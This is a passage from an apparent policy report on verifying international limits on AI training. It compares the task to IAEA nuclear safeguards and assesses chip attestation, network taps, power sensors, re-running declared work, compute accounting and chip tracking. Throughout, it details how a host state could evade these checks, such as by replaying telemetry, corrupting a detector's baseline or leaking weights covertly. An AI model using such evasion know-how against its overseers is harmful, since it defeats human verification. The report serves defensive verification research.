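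In March, inspectors also noticed that a cylinder of uranium gas was lighter than Iran had declared. In all, 1.9 kg was missing from a stock of about 1,000 kg. Iran blamed leaking valves and summer heat, then admitted in October that it had used the gas at Kalaye. The missing gas contained about 1.3 kg of natural uranium, thousands of times less than a significant quantity, but it still led inspectors to an undeclared activity. An AI verifier should likewise investigate gaps in a provider's records, even if they are far too small to hide a whole training run.

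Iran had never reported the gas, which it bought in 1991. The IAEA knew about it because the country that sold it eventually confirmed the sale after repeated inquiries. Chip vendors' export records could help an AI verifier in the same way, since a state that controls its own cloud providers can't alter a foreign seller's records.

Centrifuge experts also told the IAEA that Iran could not have reached its level of technology through published research and computer simulations alone. A verifier might similarly question a country that produced an AI model far better than its declared computing could explain. This would be weaker evidence, because a new training method could also explain the model's performance.

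Iran delayed sampling for about six months, and the uranium particles were still there. In the same time, a state could finish a 90-day training run, copy the model elsewhere and wipe the machines.

### What an AI agreement could copy

The most useful feature to copy is the division of work between the state and the inspectors. A provider's report could be the starting point, to be checked against measurements that neither the provider nor its government controls. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar system, "compute accounting," in which a data center would keep a register of what its chips did and inspectors would check it. The data center would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start almost immediately with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips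 aren't moved.

Iraq showed that inspectors also have to look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors look for it both inside known data centers and in hidden ones. An agreement that covered only declared clusters would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, particularly if inspectors could not enter neighboring buildings.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the IAEA uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections. They distinguish methods like this, which other countries can use without the suspected state's permission, from inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which need that state's consent.

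Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's board can act without proving that a state has diverted nuclear material. It only has to find that inspectors are "not able to verify" that there was no diversion. Before acting, it must give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could presume a violation if a party refuses to cooperate, and could make the refusal itself a breach.

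North Korea is the clearest example. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, IAEA investigations in 1992 revealed that the country was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, and when North Korea refused, the agency's board reported the country to the Security Council. Other governments learned a great deal from the refusal, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

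A state's refusal to admit inspectors is harder to interpret if the state never promised access. The IAEA accepted in its June report that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts, which gave Iran a respectable legal reason to refuse access. An AI agreement should therefore specify which buildings inspectors can enter, how soon, and what they can examine.

Governments will worry that inspectors might steal secrets. INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to examine it. An AI agreement could use the same rule for model weights and training code.

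### Where compute differs from uranium

A training run leaves no physical trace like the particles at Kalaye. It uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat while it lasts, but the chips look the same afterwards. Logs and saved copies of the model may remain, but the operator can erase them, so inspectors who arrive late may find only an ordinary data center. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors who can enter a data center would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden run.

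Undeclared highly enriched uranium is suspicious anywhere, but a cluster of 60,000 AI chips may be doing lawful work, such as running a chatbot or designing drugs, or it may be training a forbidden model. An inspector who counts the chips learns only what the cluster could do. Outside signs such as power consumption may not show what it is doing, but Scher and Thiergart think temporary access to the code would help.

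Compute is also harder to account for because it can't be stored. A nuclear inspector who doubts last year's figures can weigh the plutonium again, but a compute inspector can measure chip-hours only as they are used. An inspector who wasn't measuring at the time has to rely on records that someone else could have changed.

Small gaps in those records would add up. A cluster of 60,000 H100 chips provides about 130 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 34% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 82 million. If inspectors could explain all but 10 million chip-hours each quarter, about 8% of the total, no single quarter's gap would be big enough to hide such a run. But a state that used the whole gap every quarter could save the partly trained model each time and finish in just over two years. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this "protracted diversion". An AI verifier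 would have to add up unexplained computing over several years and across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might link data centers with as few as 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small ones too.

The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model will probably shrink as well, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less. A limit of 10²⁶ operations could soon be too high to prevent the models it was meant to prevent. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes more slowly, though experts disagree about what that amount is.

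Theft of model weights is also harder to notice than theft of plutonium. If a state takes 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, the plant's inventory is 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

The military exemption in nuclear safeguards would be dangerous to copy. INFCIRC/153 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that its commitments don't prohibit, such as submarine fuel. It doesn't entitle the IAEA to classified knowledge of that work. With a similar exemption for military data centers, a state could do forbidden training in the places where it would most like to hide it.

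Nuclear safeguards are also weakest in the two countries that matter most for AI. China and the United States are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons, and the IAEA applies safeguards there only at selected facilities under voluntary offers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that material at those facilities had remained in peaceful use or that the states had withdrawn it as their agreements allow. Neither government has ever had to account to the IAEA for all its nuclear material, so an AI agreement that covered all their large data centers would require more of them than nuclear safeguards ever have.

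## Checking known data centers without trusting the provider or the chip vendor

After a state declares a data center, the verifier still has to find out what the chips inside have been used for. It needs evidence from equipment that the government can't corrupt. The chips themselves may not qualify, because the company that designed them may have to obey the same government.

In a 2025 working paper for the research organization RAND, Baker and colleagues divide the problem into two checks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as described and that the data center ran no other large jobs. Evidence could come from security features in the chips, taps on network cables, power sensors, and rerunning declared jobs on machines the verifier trusts. Where a host state can interfere depends on who designs, makes, installs and reads the equipment.

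### Security features inside the chip

Many AI chips have secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software unless an approved party has signed it with a secret cryptographic key. Under an agreement, that software could record each job and issue a signed certificate showing which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier run an agreed test on a company's model without the verifier seeing the model or the company seeing the test.

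Features built into the chip give the most complete view of its work, because other methods observe the chip from outside. But the vendor designs these features, has them manufactured, and normally holds the signing key. The provider installs the chips, and the verifier only reads the results.

A government that wanted false certificates could order its own chip firm to sign a second version of the system software that left out certain jobs. It could also demand the key or tell the firm not to repair a flaw. Changing the chip's physical design would be harder to keep secret. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that such a change needs several layers of approval and many employees would know about it. Signing software would probably involve far fewer people.

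China's intelligence and security laws give Beijing a strong claim on this kind of help, and would probably require the firm to keep it secret. Washington would have a weaker legal case, because a court might treat sabotaged software as a new product that the government can't demand under the Defense Production Act. Washington could still offer the vendor a contract or threaten it with export controls.

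Even an honest vendor may not be able to offer a secure chip. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Software updates can't repair hardware flaws, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

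A verifier could look for sabotage by taking randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and comparing them under an electron microscope with the vendor's disclosed design. It would also have to check that design for backdoors. Another option is to cancel the vendor's signing key and let the verifier approve software instead. The vendor's government could then no longer order the vendor to sign a false version, but the host state would worry about what the verifier might sign.

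Chips also report their own power use, temperature and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator controls the software that collects the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent readings or replay ones recorded during a permitted job, and that no improvement in the analysis would reveal this.

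### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip that the American company had designed for China to comply with US export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that it expected to resume H20 sales. The regulator cited calls by US legislators for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature.

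Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and it had commercial and diplomatic reasons to cast doubt on an American product. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the question either, since a company under a secret order would also deny it. The dispute is better evidence of what China would reject as a way to verify AI agreements. Some proposals call for chips that report their location and block forbidden work, and the regulator suspected Nvidia of selling similar chips.

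American inspectors would worry that Huawei's Ascend AI chips in a Chinese data center could leave a forbidden training run out of their records. Beijing, by contrast, fears that American chips could spy or shut down on command. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced a version of Confidential Computing, but inspectors who relied on it would have to trust Huawei's design and keys. There is no public proof of a backdoor in Ascend chips, but that offers little reassurance, as does Nvidia's denial about its own chips.

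Built-in features are therefore most useful when the suspected government is not the vendor's own. Certificates from Nvidia chips in Hangzhou would be fairly good evidence about the Chinese government, which could tamper with the chips but has much less power over Nvidia than the US government does. Certificates from the same chips in Virginia would be weaker evidence about the US government. A verifier would like each country to use its rival's chips, but neither is likely to do so in its most important data centers.

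### Taps on the cables

Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this problem. Inspectors can add them to chips already in use, and the parties can choose a simple design they have all examined. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same open design in every country. The host state would scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart to check that they can't be used to spy. The verifier would buy the devices from suppliers it trusts and put them in tamper-evident enclosures.

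A network tap copies some of the data passing through a cable so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but Nvidia's links there are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Tapping them would require redesigned hardware and probably the vendor's help, which would mean trusting the vendor again. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. Even there, at 100 gigabytes per second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples.

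The host state could interfere by encrypting the traffic and withholding the key, or by laying a cable that avoids the tap. Even with good samples, checking that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved research problem.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of the data center instead. The gateway would compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the data entering or leaving. The hash would change if the data changed. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the provider would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and require the provider to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the provider had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting the misreporting.

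The gateway contains no processor that both sides have to trust. The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes, and the host relies on a separate device that controls when the hashes leave, so their timing can't carry secrets. Each side can watch the other's output through an optical splitter, a passive component that sends part of the light down a second fiber. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

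A state could still hide data in small variations in a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The gateway also can't detect training itself, only results that leave through it. A government could run the finished model in the same building and send out short answers, or have someone carry the model out on a hard drive. The design therefore depends on guards and cameras that the host state can't control.

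Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder limit for data centers meant to run finished models, not train new ones. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text but not the enormous volume of intermediate results that chips exchange in a large training run. If the chips were H100s running at 34% of their peak speed, one group could complete about 3 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, or about 1/300 of a 10²⁶-operation run. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to keep checking that nobody had added a faster cable.

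### Sensors on the power supply

A probe clamped around a chip's power cables can measure the current without relying on the chip's software. The verifier can design, buy and read its own probe, and needs the host state only for access. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one on a single Nvidia H200, making 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier distinguished training, running a finished model, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training has a recognizable pattern because the chip regularly stops its heaviest calculations to update the model, which changes the current.

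Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four tricks to disguise training, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught each of the first three at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. The fourth trick mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into its ordinary work of answering prompts. Adding a rule that looks for a dip in current during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The four tricks slowed training by 28–69%, so a state that used them would need more chips or more time.

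Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else, so a verifier would not have to guess how a state might cheat. On one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The verifier's recording of permitted work is the weak point, because the operator controls the chip during the recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the detector's alarm threshold. The detector then completely missed the best-hidden training run, in which the chip trained one model while running another. It raised no extra alarms that might have revealed the sabotage. It still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

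Inspectors would therefore have to be present during the recording and make sure no training takes place. They would also need several recording sessions, because with a recording from only one day, the detector flagged 29% of permitted work on other days. Afterwards, they should test the detector with well-disguised training.

Neither experiment resembles a large data center. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, or internal values, which is tiny by current standards. His detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate sensors on 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Combining readings from many chips should help, but the experiment did not test this. The probe also missed the current the chip draws through its slot on the circuit board. A host state could exploit such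 a gap by adding a second power supply that nobody measures.

### Running declared work again

A state could also declare a harmless job that it never ran and use the chips for something else. To catch this, a verifier can repeat random parts of the declared work. For training, the provider saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks one copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy. If the chips were supposed to be answering users' questions, the verifier regenerates some of the answers.

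A small sample is enough if the state has to invent a lot of work. If 15% of the declared work is false, 20 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false segment.

The false segment might still pass the check. A state could join pieces of different training runs, or submit code that copies finished values out of its "training data" instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues describe defenses, such as requiring the provider to use training data in a verifiably random order and checking that the code has the normal structure of training, but they warn that new attacks are possible. Results can also differ slightly without any cheating because chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies or require software that gives identical results every time. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published such software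 in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

The code and models are valuable secrets, so both sides would guard the cluster where the verifier repeats the work. The verifier would supply, secure and operate the machines. The host state would guard the space around them, block radio signals, and monitor any information that leaves, which could be as little as a pass or fail result.

Reproducing declared work can also require trusting the chip vendor. If the work ran on Huawei chips, the verifier might need Huawei chips to reproduce it exactly, and a backdoor could make those chips detect the test and return the expected answer. The verifier could instead require the provider to convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts. Simulating the suspect chip in software would also avoid the backdoor, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much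 as using the chip, so it would work only for very small samples.

### An example of compute accounting

After confirming the declared work, the verifier can estimate how much other work the data center could have done:

unexplained operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × plausible utilization − confirmed work

Suppose a data center has 50,000 H100s. At their nominal peak speed, they could perform 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the verifier has confirmed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, the unexplained remainder depends heavily on the utilization it assumes:

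| Assumed utilization | Work the chips could have done | Unexplained operations |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.32 × 10²⁶ | 0.02 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.56 × 10²⁶ | 0.26 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.94 × 10²⁶ | 0.64 × 10²⁶ |

At 34%, almost nothing is missing. At 50%, the remainder from two such quarters would be enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations.

The right utilization figure is hard to choose because it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, so that a state can't gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than the verifier expected. But if the verifier assumed 50%, an honest provider whose chips ran at 34% would seem to be hiding most of a large training run. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such providers improve their efficiency, perhaps with compensation.

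A vendor under its government's control could also distort the result by understating the speed of its chips. If the chips in the example were 20% faster than their specifications, they could have done 1.87 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization. The true remainder would be 5.7 × 10²⁵, more than twice the verifier's estimate. To rule this out, inspectors would have to compare the chips with known ones or examine their circuits.

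A trusted power meter would not fully resolve these uncertainties, even though every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates how much hidden work such a meter would fail to rule out. The energy per operation depends on the numbers the chip multiplies, their precision and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A state could therefore do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work, without drawing more power than an honest operator might.

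From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that the hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the machine's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster, less precise number format. They also found that a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The worst case fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work under observed conditions.

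If that 5.9% applied to the 50,000 H100s, a state could hide about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations each quarter and reach 10²⁶ in about 13 months. Power readings alone are therefore too imprecise for compute accounting, but combined with repeated work, they could slow a large hidden run.

### What existed by late 2026

| Method | What developers had built or tested | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Commercial chips with secure boot and Confidential Computing, and a British government pilot that used the latter for confidential AI safety tests | Protection against a government that controls the vendor |
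| Network taps | Many of the components, and a software simulation of part of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway | A complete gateway, taps between individual chips, and a way to check a whole workload from its traffic |
| Power sensors | Experiments on single chips | Tests on large clusters and against a state that adapts its methods |
| Repeating declared work | Small experiments, and software that gives identical results each time | A cluster that rival states jointly guard, and reliable defenses against invented work |
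| Inspectors and cameras | Long experience in nuclear inspections, and ordinary security cameras in data centers | An agreement that gives inspectors access |

A verifier that had to start in late 2026 could count chips and monitor entrances, but could not reliably establish what a large cluster had computed if the host state was determined to hide it. Baker and colleagues think the technical methods could eventually work but will probably be evadable until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one design, in which a secure processor beside each AI chip checks the chip's work inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop and test a version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for this family of devices in 2024.

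### Inspectors inside the data center

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Resident inspectors, who work at a data center permanently, could count the chips, check seals and cameras, look for extra cables, and select chips at random for examination. They could also supervise the recordings used to train a power sensor to recognize permitted work. Whistleblower programs and interviews could help them detect tampering with the equipment.

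*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labor and that periodic visits leave gaps. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Resident inspectors can't see what the chips are calculating, but they make it harder for the host state to tamper with the devices that measure their work. They could also check during construction that the building matches its plans, when a hidden room is easier to find.

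The host state can still delay visas, close parts of the building on the pretext of safety, follow inspectors or try to bribe them. An agreement could limit these tactics by giving inspectors the right to reach any rack within an hour and to replace an expelled colleague within a few days.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits that the verifier can demand when it suspects something. At a declared data center, they let the verifier check places that resident inspectors don't normally enter, such as a locked hall next door or an electrical substation. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six included challenge inspections, five included tamper-proof cameras, and only three included repeating declared work.

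### Protecting commercial and military secrets

Monitoring equipment could leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and parameter values of AI models, and other research that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A very detailed power recording might therefore reveal more than whether a chip is training.

Collecting less data can reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current 10 million times per second, but their classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements. The agreement could limit sensors to the slower rate. Inspectors could also read the sensors only inside the data center, with an escort from the host state, and leave with just the result.

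Military sites are harder to check, because a government may not want foreigners to know even what type of work its chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its technical body choose different checks for different sites, depending partly on their importance to national security. Governments probably wouldn't sign without this flexibility, but weaker checks at military sites would create the same loophole as exempting them.

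A limit on the number of chips would be safer. Inspectors could count the chips at a classified site and confirm that no fast link connects them to other clusters, without learning what the chips are used for. With 2,000 H100s at 34% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four and a half years. Governments that want larger secret clusters would have to accept closer checks. The US government would face this choice immediately, since El Capitan, its classified supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, has about 44,000 chips.

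### Switching the chips off

The draft treaty would also require the host state to switch the chips off if the available checks are not good enough, and inspectors or approved devices would continually confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort. They expect it to remain reliable when other methods fail, because a single operator can cut the power to a whole building.

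Confirming that chips are off is much easier than working out what they have been calculating. Chips that are off draw no current, produce no heat and send no data. Inspectors could seal the power switches and leave cameras running, without having to trust the vendor or read anyone's code.

The host state still controls the power switch, so inspectors can ask it to cut the power but can't stop soldiers from turning it back on. A remote kill switch inside each chip would give the verifier more control, but a rival that took over the kill switch could disable a country's AI industry during a crisis. China's regulator claimed to see this danger in the H20. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would reduce the danger but could also let one of them protect a violator by refusing approval.

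Shutdowns are expensive for honest states. If a chip-hour is worth $2, switching off 50,000 chips costs $2.4 million a day, not counting the harm to customers who lose service. Under a strict reading of the draft treaty's rule, a large share of the world's AI chips might have to stay off with the technology of late 2026, and few governments would accept that. Governments might accept intermediate steps, such as slowing the links between groups of chips while inspectors investigate.

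The agreement should treat a refusal to cut the power, or an unauthorized restart, as a breach, so that other governments can respond within days.

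## Finding undeclared data centers and chips

Inspectors can check only the data centers they know about. A government that controls its cloud providers can get one to leave a site off its list, or build a site itself without telling any provider. The verifier then has to find the site by tracking chips, looking for the building, or hearing from someone who has worked there.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on each country's own authorities for part of this search, because they can easily get records such as universities' hardware purchases. That makes sense when the violator is a company, but when it is the state, the same authorities may be hiding the site.

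### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart think tracking AI chips is more reliable than looking for data centers. Over 80% of the power that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for large data centers would mostly find sites with no AI chips. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories.

TSMC not only makes nearly all advanced logic chips but also does most of the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits, have no rival for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a tracking system that uses these bottlenecks:

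1. Inspectors record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until somebody installs it in a monitored data center.
2. Governments normally refuse to let chips, or the machines that make them, leave the system.
3. Any factory that inspectors can't track stops production.

If the system works, no new chips reach hidden sites, and the verifier only has to find chips that already existed when the agreement began. Baker and colleagues suggest checking each chip's declared history with inspections, cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers. They think inspectors could perhaps establish the locations and owners of many existing chips too.

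Verifiers could also check declarations against suppliers' records. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to estimate the memory, packaging and advanced logic that different AI chips use. A verifier could work backwards from component sales to estimate how many chips were made. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 40,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, need 200,000 stacks. If a memory maker sold 200,000 more stacks than the declared chips could contain, the verifier would know that those stacks were unaccounted for.

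This check is strongest when the suppliers are outside the violator's control. China can't order a South Korean company to falsify its sales records. The United States has more influence over suppliers because Nvidia, AMD and Micron are headquartered there. It can't legally command TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan or the two South Korean memory makers, but the Taiwanese and South Korean governments depend on American military support and might agree to keep the sales secret.

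### When the state makes its own chips

Tracking chips is less effective if the violator can make them at home. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories make with older lithography machines, so an inventory of ASML's most advanced machines would miss this production. The Chinese government could also tell the factories what to report, just as it could tell a cloud provider.

A chip factory can easily hide working chips by reporting them as defective, because many of the chips it makes really are defective. Suppose it makes 50,000 chips a month, of which 60% work, but reports that only 50% do. It can then set aside 5,000 working chips a month and have 40,000 after eight months. To prevent this, inspectors would have to test the rejected chips themselves and watch the factory destroy them.

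China's AI chip production is still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates, in a report listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks memory. It expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Foreign memory makers' records will therefore reveal less about Chinese chips each year.

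Even a small share of the world's chip production is enough for a forbidden training run. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s by August 2026. If its chips ran at 34% of their peak speed and matched H100s at the precision used for training, the data center could complete 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks.

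A state might also build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible for frontier chips today because the factory would be too large and complex, and they expect it to remain infeasible for some years. The foreign companies that sell chipmaking equipment would also have records of their shipments.

### How many chips nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to show how far public records can trace existing chips:

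| Group of frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to Chinese owners as a group | 1.12 million |
| Owned by others, some of them unknown | 3.36 million |
| In data centers that Epoch AI has identified | About 3 million, or 15% of the total |

Researchers could probably narrow the first gap, between the total and the traced chips. Epoch AI thinks many of the "other" owners are smaller cloud companies, firms that buy their own chips, scientific laboratories, and government-supported projects. Koopmanschap and Barten believe researchers could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is still about 25 times as many as a run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

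Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or what they do. The missing locations matter more when the suspect is a state, which could divert 40,000 chips from a company with accurate ownership records. Those chips would be about 0.2% of the world total, so a verifier would have to count the chips at each site. The 15% figure is probably well below what a full search could achieve, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

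These counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google. Every month without tracking adds more chips whose history inspectors would have to reconstruct.

Customs records roughly show where chips end up. Epoch AI used them to estimate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese data centers as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to get.

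#### What smuggling reveals about tracking

Governments have done poorly at tracking chips under US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators detected. Epoch AI assumed it was between 10% and 80%.

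The best-known gap concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, but that many chips would be enough for a forbidden run. Comparing sales records with an on-site count revealed the gap, and a verifier would need to make the same comparison everywhere.

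Trade statistics can point to undeclared chips without a site visit. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The larger figure came from China, which could stop publishing it or change how it classifies servers. When China is the suspect, the verifier should rely more on records from the countries that make and ship the chips.

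Chip tracking may work better under an agreement than current smuggling figures suggest. Today's controls let exporters ship chips to many countries and mostly rely on buyers to report where the chips are. Tracking every chip to a monitored building would leave fewer chances for diversion, but it would also require many more governments to cooperate.

### What satellites and electricity records show

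Large data centers are easy to see from above. Epoch AI used seven high-resolution satellite images, along with company disclosures and other sources, to track construction at Huawei's Horinger site. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, colored streaks on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, so Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating. In March 2026, it saw water vapor above that building's cooling towers but none above a newer building, which still had a crane over it. By May, the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August, the site had 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

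The images are good evidence that analysts can find and measure a large, ordinary data center in China without permission, but Huawei was not trying to hide the construction. It began with an official ceremony, and a local government later announced that one building was complete. The images also can't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also presents satellite images as a useful independent check on published lists of data centers, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

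Cooling equipment is usually the clearest sign. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how it changes with the size of the site. The times in this table assume that the chips run at 34% of their peak speed:

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to complete 10²⁶ operations | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 11 months | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
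| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9 years | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 93 years | Small outdoor units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would be unusual. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

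The reported limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study can't establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may do better. False alarms are also a problem, because a program that wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million it examined.

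#### Power and heat

Data centers draw a large, steady amount of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A power company's records might reveal a data center that looks like a warehouse. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns of power use. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The average mine has 75 megawatts, which is more than enough for a forbidden run. If an owner claimed that a site was a mine, the verifier could ask for proof that it had produced as many mining results as its power use implied, since anyone can check those results.

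The state can also get power without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a government could secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for distributed training, though not easily.

Heat is harder to eliminate. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for this reason, but they note that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data center inside a power plant, where heat is expected. Aluminum smelters could also hide a data center, and the draft superintelligence treaty suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

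A state that used its own chips might be easier to find because its data centers could need more power. The Horinger site draws about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, roughly twice as much as a site with H100s. A Chinese cluster equivalent to 40,000 H100s would need about 84 megawatts for its computers if it used the same Huawei chips, compared with about 40 megawatts if it used H100s.

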